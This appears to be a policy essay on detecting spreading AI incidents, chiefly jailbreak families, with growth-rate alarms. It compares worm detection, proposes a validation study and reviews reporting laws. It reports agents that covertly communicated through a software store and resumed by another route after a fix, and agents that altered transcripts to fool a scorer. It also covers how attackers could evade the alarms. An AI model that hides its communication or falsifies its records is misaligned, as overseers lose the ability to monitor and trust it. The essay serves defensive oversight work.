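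Public reports could not have given any warning. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July in its technical report on the incident. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. A growth alarm might have helped only inside OpenAI, on a live count of messages in the software store.

### Internet worms

The closest precedent for such an internal alarm comes from computer worms about two decades ago. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help, so it is clearly contagious. In 2001, the number of machines infected by the Code Red worm doubled about every 37 minutes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that infections by the later worm Slammer doubled about every 8.5 seconds on 25 January 2003. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines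 and reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

Later that year, Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, proposed an alarm based on estimated growth rates. Both worms looked for victims by contacting addresses at random, so many of their attempts reached addresses that no computer was using. The method has three steps:

1. Count the attempts that arrive at a large set of unused addresses in each short interval.
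2. Re-estimate the growth rate after every interval, using a standard technique for separating a signal from noise.
3. Give a warning when the estimate settles at a steady positive value instead of wandering around zero.

The third step distinguishes the method from a simple threshold. Ordinary mischief can cause a high count or a brief jump, but rarely exponential growth at a constant rate. In simulations of Code Red and Slammer, the method detected the worm when it had infected 1 to 2 percent of vulnerable computers.

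How useful an early warning would have been depends on the doubling time. On a simple S-shaped curve, growth from 1 to 50 percent takes ln 99 divided by the growth rate, which is about four hours for Code Red and 56 seconds for Slammer. Administrators might have had time to act against Code Red, but only an automatic response could have worked against Slammer. Slammer's exponential growth was also brief, because its own traffic soon clogged the networks it used, and its scanning peaked after about three minutes.

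Records of machine scanning suited the method much better than news reports of AI incidents would. Early in Slammer's spread, an infected machine sent about 4,000 attempts a second, so a monitor covering one address in every 4,096 would have received about one a second from each infected machine. The monitor observed a known, constant share of the activity, as premise 1 requires. The records were also immediate and numerous, and there were few innocent reasons to contact an unused address. News reports of AI incidents have none of these advantages. Developers' logs of prompts, accounts and agents' actions are much closer to the data the worm researchers had.

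### When developers and attackers react

A successful response changes the growth trend that an analyst would extrapolate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but Google says that such problems need long-term work. Governments can also cut off access to a model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that an alleged jailbreak led the US government to do this to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Incidents involving a withdrawn model stop whether or not the jailbreak was spreading, so the decline afterwards cannot show whether the warning was right.

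A fix may also fail to last. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents using the software store as a message board but advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the store offline and restricted what agents could do with it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day agents were communicating again by another route. The growth rate before the fix would not have helped predict this second wave. OpenAI notes that the agents behind the new board came from a model it had trained while the old board existed, so the model may have retained the habit. The June alert also suggests that earlier detection would not have been enough, since OpenAI had a warning two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue.

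Attackers can adapt to the alarm too. If an agency announces that it will act when incidents double in less than 14 days, a group that doubles its victims every 15 days will never trigger the rule. Starting from one victim, it will have 4,096 after 180 days. A group could also file many false reports, either to set off so many alarms that officials stop responding or to raise the usual count so high that a real increase looks small. False reports would be easy to add to a count based on posts on X and harder to add to a database whose editors check each entry.

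Agents may alter the evidence. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it examined, in which an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. The cases were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer. Still, anyone counting misbehaviour from such transcripts would rely on records that the agents could change.

A disease can evolve to evade surveillance without any intent. In 2006 the Swedish researchers Ripa and Nilsson reported on a strain of chlamydia that lacked the piece of DNA that widely used tests looked for. The strain had spread undetected, and the first sign of it was a fall of about a quarter in one county's recorded infections, which an alarm for growth would not have caught.

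People's reactions can complicate disease control. *The nexus between disease surveillance, adaptive human behavior and epidemic containment* (Espinoza, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) models an epidemic in which detection prompts an official warning. News of the warning spreads from person to person, and those who hear it take precautions for about ten days on average. The epidemic is smallest when people react at an intermediate time. If they react too early, they relax while most of the population is still susceptible, and the disease comes back. If they react too late, most of the damage is already done. With quarantine but no change in behaviour, earlier detection is always better.

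Espinoza and colleagues obtained this result for a single, temporary response, so it does not justify ignoring early alarms. A permanent fix to a model would not wear off as people's caution does. The effect of public warnings about AI misuse might wear off, and a warning about a jailbreak also reveals that it exists, a risk that the epidemic model leaves out.

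## What a validation study for an AI incident alarm would need

Nobody appears to have published a test of a doubling-time alarm on AI incidents. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found none, although a developer could have run such a test privately. The closest work is by Abraham and colleagues, who call it exploratory and say that it describes reporting patterns, not true incident rates. Other kinds of trigger have had little testing either. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran ten incidents through a set of criteria for alerting governments, and they knew of no earlier attempt to check such criteria against real cases.

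A test would be feasible for at least one kind of event, the reuse of a jailbreak across accounts at a single developer. The developer's logs record the date of every attempt, and people at least sometimes copy jailbreaks from one another.

### A study of one jailbreak family

A jailbreak family is a group of prompts that use the same trick in different words. The numbers below are proposals that evaluators would adjust to the size of the service and finalize before looking at any results.

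| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Case definition | An account uses a prompt from the family and gets an answer that the developer's written policy forbids |
| Unit of count | An account's first success, leaving out accounts that share a payment method or device with an earlier one |
| Denominator | Accounts active in the same seven days |
| Reference standard | A true episode is one in which at least 100 unrelated accounts succeed within 28 days and auditors trace at least half of a random sample to copying |
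| Alarm rule | At least 20 new accounts in the last seven days, a doubling time of seven days or less since the previous seven, and a 95 percent interval that excludes zero growth |
| Naive comparator | At least 20 new accounts in the last seven days, whatever the growth |
| Horizon | The 100th account arrives 2 to 14 days after the alarm |
| Pass marks | The rule catches at least 18 of 20 true episodes, at least half its alarms are right, and it gives at most half as many false alarms as the comparator |

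Most of these cases would be hazards under the OECD's definition, because a forbidden answer does no harm until somebody uses it. Passing would show that a rule can detect a spreading jailbreak, but evaluators would still have to find out whether harm follows, perhaps by comparing episodes with victims' later complaints and entries in public databases.

The table below shows how much notice the rule would give if growth were perfectly smooth and the logs had no delay.

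| Doubling time | Accounts so far when the alarm goes off | Days until the 100th account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 | 2.3 |
| 3 days | 25 | 6.0 |
| 7 days | 48 | 7.4 |

The slowest family sets off the alarm later because a rise from 10 accounts to 20 is too small to rule out zero growth, and a rise from 12 to 24 is just large enough. A family that doubles every ten days can also become a true episode, but the rule would normally miss it. If such families are common, the rule will fail its first pass mark.

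The growth rule can never go off before the comparator, because the comparator's only condition is also one of the growth rule's conditions. The growth rule's only possible advantage is fewer false alarms. For example, if about 20 new accounts used the same old trick every week, the comparator would be on permanently, while the growth rule would rarely go off.

Evaluators would need a written description of the family and an automated classifier that stays the same throughout the study. If the developer changes the model or its safeguards within the two weeks that the rule compares, the rule should return "cannot be determined". The developer's staff would keep fixing jailbreaks as usual, without seeing the alarms. If they fix one before the 14 days are up, evaluators cannot know whether it would have reached 100 accounts, so they could report the results twice, counting alarms for such jailbreaks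 first as right and then as wrong. They should also record the day on which staff first noticed each family, because an alarm is less useful if staff have already noticed the problem.

The auditors should come from outside the company and not see the alarms either. After each 28-day period, they would search the stored logs again, including for variants the classifier missed, and compare a sample of prompts with earlier ones and with public posts. This requires more access than developers have usually given. When OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate the Hugging Face break-in, it limited them to 18 days of activity, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

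### Where the data could come from

Developers' logs are the only source fast enough for this alarm, but they are also the source that outsiders can check least.

| Source | Delay | Completeness | Independence from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' usage logs | Minutes to a day | Nearly all use of the developer's own service | None without outside auditors |
| Shared threat reports | Often weeks or months | Cases that a developer caught and chose to describe | Low |
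| Public databases | From a day to many months | Mostly harm that reached the news | High |
| Mandatory reports | Days after discovery | Only the gravest events | Partial, since developers write them and officials review them |

Sidhu and colleagues describe how developers monitor their own services. Fast classifiers screen prompts and answers as they occur, slower ones re-examine what those flag, and developers periodically review the combined logs for problems that both missed. Monitors still miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A study based on logs should therefore also collect users' complaints.

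AI companies' logs don't cover models that people run on their own computers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto demonstration from June 2026 in which publicly available local models powered a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors identified a cluster of influence operations funded by Russian military intelligence, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even complete data from every developer would not have revealed the pattern.

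A jailbreak can also move between companies. If eight accounts use it at each of five developers in a week, no developer reaches the threshold of 20, although there are 40 cases in all. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado say that a trigger based on accelerating frequency needs shared definitions, compatible formats and agreements to exchange data.

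Some organization would have to hold the combined counts. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting systems in nine American industries and calls aviation's the gold standard among voluntary systems that regulators do not run. The aviation regulator has NASA run it, and people trust NASA with their mistakes because it has no power over airlines and can promise anonymity. A similar body could pool jailbreak counts without publishing any one company's figures. Public databases can't easily do this because, as Wei and Heim note, they lack industry support and often lack the detail needed to learn from an incident.

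### What the reporting laws require in December 2026

New laws might seem to solve the problem of access, but they cover the wrong events for this study. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the three laws define the term identically. It has four categories:

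- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

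A hundred accounts sharing a jailbreak would not normally fit any of these.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. According to the statute's text as reproduced by CounselStack, a legal research service, developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an anonymised summary every year, but annual totals are too infrequent for calculating a doubling time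 of days or weeks.

At a hearing in August, a state official said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the law, according to Mission Local. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. California is still working out how to sort the reports it receives, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the state must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

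New York's reporting duty does not yet apply. The governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The text published by the New York State Senate gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that it has occurred. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that they too are exempt from public records law. New York's yearly summaries start in 2028, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide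 Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform financial regulators already use. That would help officials compare cases but would not give outside evaluators access.

Under one of the EU AI Act's two reporting duties, providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty has applied since August 2025.

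The second duty, in Article 73, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, to report to national authorities, according to the European Commission's notice about draft guidance, *AI Act* (2025). Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The Commission expected the duty to start in August 2026, but amendments have since postponed the obligations on high-risk systems. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It is unclear whether the amendments postponed Article 73 itself,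 but regulators will probably receive few such reports before the other obligations begin. The amendments also require some serious incident reports to go to the AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Under both duties, a "serious incident" generally involves harm that has already happened. Officials with access to mandatory reports could use them to check whether a jailbreak episode ended in grave harm, but not to track the episode as it grew.

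### How many episodes would be enough

Suppose the rule meets its first pass mark and catches 18 of 20 true episodes. Its measured sensitivity is 90 percent, but its true sensitivity could be much lower.

| Episodes caught | 95 percent interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% |
| 63 of 70 | 80% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |

Twenty episodes are thus enough to show that the rule catches about two-thirds or more. To show that it catches at least four-fifths, evaluators would need about 70 episodes at the same success rate. The share of alarms that are correct is just as uncertain. If 20 of 40 alarms are correct, the interval runs from 34 to 66 percent.

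Estimating the false-alarm rate requires even more data. If the chance of a false alarm in a quiet week is f, the chance of seeing none in 52 quiet weeks is (1 − f)^52, which is still 5 percent when f is 5.6 percent. A year without false alarms is therefore compatible with a rate near 6 percent a week, or about three a year.

In the earlier example, where spread began in 1 of every 200 category-weeks, specificity had to reach 99.6 percent for half the alarms to be right. Demonstrating that specificity with 95 percent confidence would take about 750 quiet weeks (ln 0.05 / ln 0.996), even if there were no false alarms. For one jailbreak family, that is more than 14 years.

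Evaluators could watch 50 families at once and collect 750 family-weeks in 15 weeks, but the families would not be independent. A news story about jailbreaks, or the release of a new model, could affect all of them in the same week. The usual correction divides the number of observations by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of families and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.1, which is only a guess, 50 families provide as much information as about 8.5 independent ones, and the study takes 88 weeks.

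Nobody outside the developers knows whether enough true episodes exist. Shen, Chen and colleagues found 131 groups of similar jailbreak prompts from ChatGPT's first year, so families seem to be plentiful. If one family in ten reached 100 accounts, there would be about 13 episodes a year, and collecting 20 would take 18 months. By then the developer would probably have replaced its models, perhaps more than once, and the first episodes might not be comparable with the last. Pooling data from several developers would be quicker. Similarly, Gomez and colleagues conclude that too few AI incidents in general are on record to establish reliable baselines, and that doing so will probably require data from more than one developer.

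Simulated episodes, inserted into real logs from quiet weeks, could partly make up for the lack of real ones. Evaluators could vary how fast each episode grows, how many accounts it reaches and how much users reword the prompt. They could find out with little effort that a rule doesn't work, but they couldn't confirm that it does, because they would have to assume how a jailbreak spreads from person to person, and nobody has measured that.

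A harmless tracer might measure how long people take to pass on a trick. The developer could add a hidden phrase that makes the chatbot answer in verse, tell a few users about it, and log everyone who tries it. Each tracer would produce a real chain of sharing with a known beginning, and a few dozen could give a decent estimate. But users may well share a joke more openly than a way to get help with a cyberattack, so tracers should not count towards the 20 episodes.

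### Matching the evidence to the action

How good an alarm must be depends on what people will do when it goes off. Let B be the net benefit of acting when the alarm is right and C the cost of acting when it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is right exceeds

C / (C + B)

The ratios in this table are invented, but the order of the actions is probably right.

| Action | C : B | Share of alarms that must be right | Evidence to require first |
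|---|---|---|---|
| A closer look | 1 : 19 | 5% | A replay on past logs |
| A call to developers | 1 : 4 | 20% | A silent trial at one developer |
| A public warning | 1 : 1 | 50% | Silent trials at several developers, and someone's confirmation of this case |
| Restriction of a model | 9 : 1 | 90% | Direct evidence of grave harm or danger, whatever the growth rate |

In the earlier example, only 7 percent of alarms were right (80 true and 995 false), which is enough to justify only a closer look. But a closer look can improve the odds. Suppose an analyst reads the conversations and confirms 90 percent of the true alarms and 5 percent of the false ones. That leaves 72 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so 59 percent of confirmed alarms are right. By these ratios, a call to developers would be easily justified.

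Officials should normally call the developer before issuing a public warning, because publicizing a jailbreak that still works lets more people know it exists.

A growth alarm alone should never be grounds for restricting a model. Withdrawing a widely used product disrupts many people who have done nothing wrong, and a doubling time doesn't measure how bad each event is. Governments may also need to restrict a model when there is no trend to measure, as the US government reportedly did with Claude Fable 5.

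### One grave event or many small ones

Gomez and colleagues propose a framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and it relies on severity and shared causes instead of growth. An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. **Causation.** Was AI a causal factor?
2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude the incident, for example because it is military?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, the case goes straight to escalation, even if nobody has yet come to harm.
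4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. **Severity.** Does the harm reach level 4 of 5?
6. **Spread across borders.** Does containing it require other countries' help?
7. **Irreversibility.** Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

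The possible outcomes are escalating the case, sending a lower-level alert or discarding it. Gomez and colleagues considered making speed of spread a separate criterion but included it in the sixth, because they judged it "relevant to urgency but not independently escalation-determining".

The framework escalated five of the ten test incidents, issued alerts for two and discarded three. This usefully checks whether an assessor can apply the criteria, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because there was no independent verdict on which incidents deserved escalation. Two of the escalations also look weakly supported. They concerned psychological harm to chatbot users and sexualised deepfakes that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Neither incident reached level 4 on the numerical scale in any single category of harm, so escalating them depended on a judgement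 that the combined harm was worse.

Grave events call for action before there is a trend. WHO's rules, for example, require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues justify the same approach when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. A growth rule would be too slow for such events, because distinguishing a doubling from no growth takes about 36 events (12 and then 24), and no government should wait for that many thefts of model weights before it acts. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have met the third criterion as a loss of developer control, but it would have been only a single point on a chart of such break-ins.

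The case for a growth alarm is strongest where each event is too small for anyone to escalate. One account getting one forbidden answer would always fail the severity test. The fourth criterion allows an assessor to combine a hundred such cases, but only after someone has noticed that they belong together. It also doesn't distinguish between cases that accumulated over a week and over a year, which a developer would want to know.

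Gomez and colleagues come close to proposing such an alarm. They point out that some harms are continuous. For instance, OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 of its weekly users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An alarm triggered by the presence of such harm would always be on. They suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger could be a spike above the baseline or a sustained increase over a set period. This approach would first need agreed categories of harm and continuous data, but developers currently publish only occasional snapshots.

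An agency could reasonably run both systems. Any event on the short list in the third criterion would go straight to officials, and analysts would use a growth alarm to choose which of many small clusters to read first. Using the alarm this way requires only the weakest evidence in the table of actions, a replay on past logs. A developer that has kept its logs could begin that replay now.
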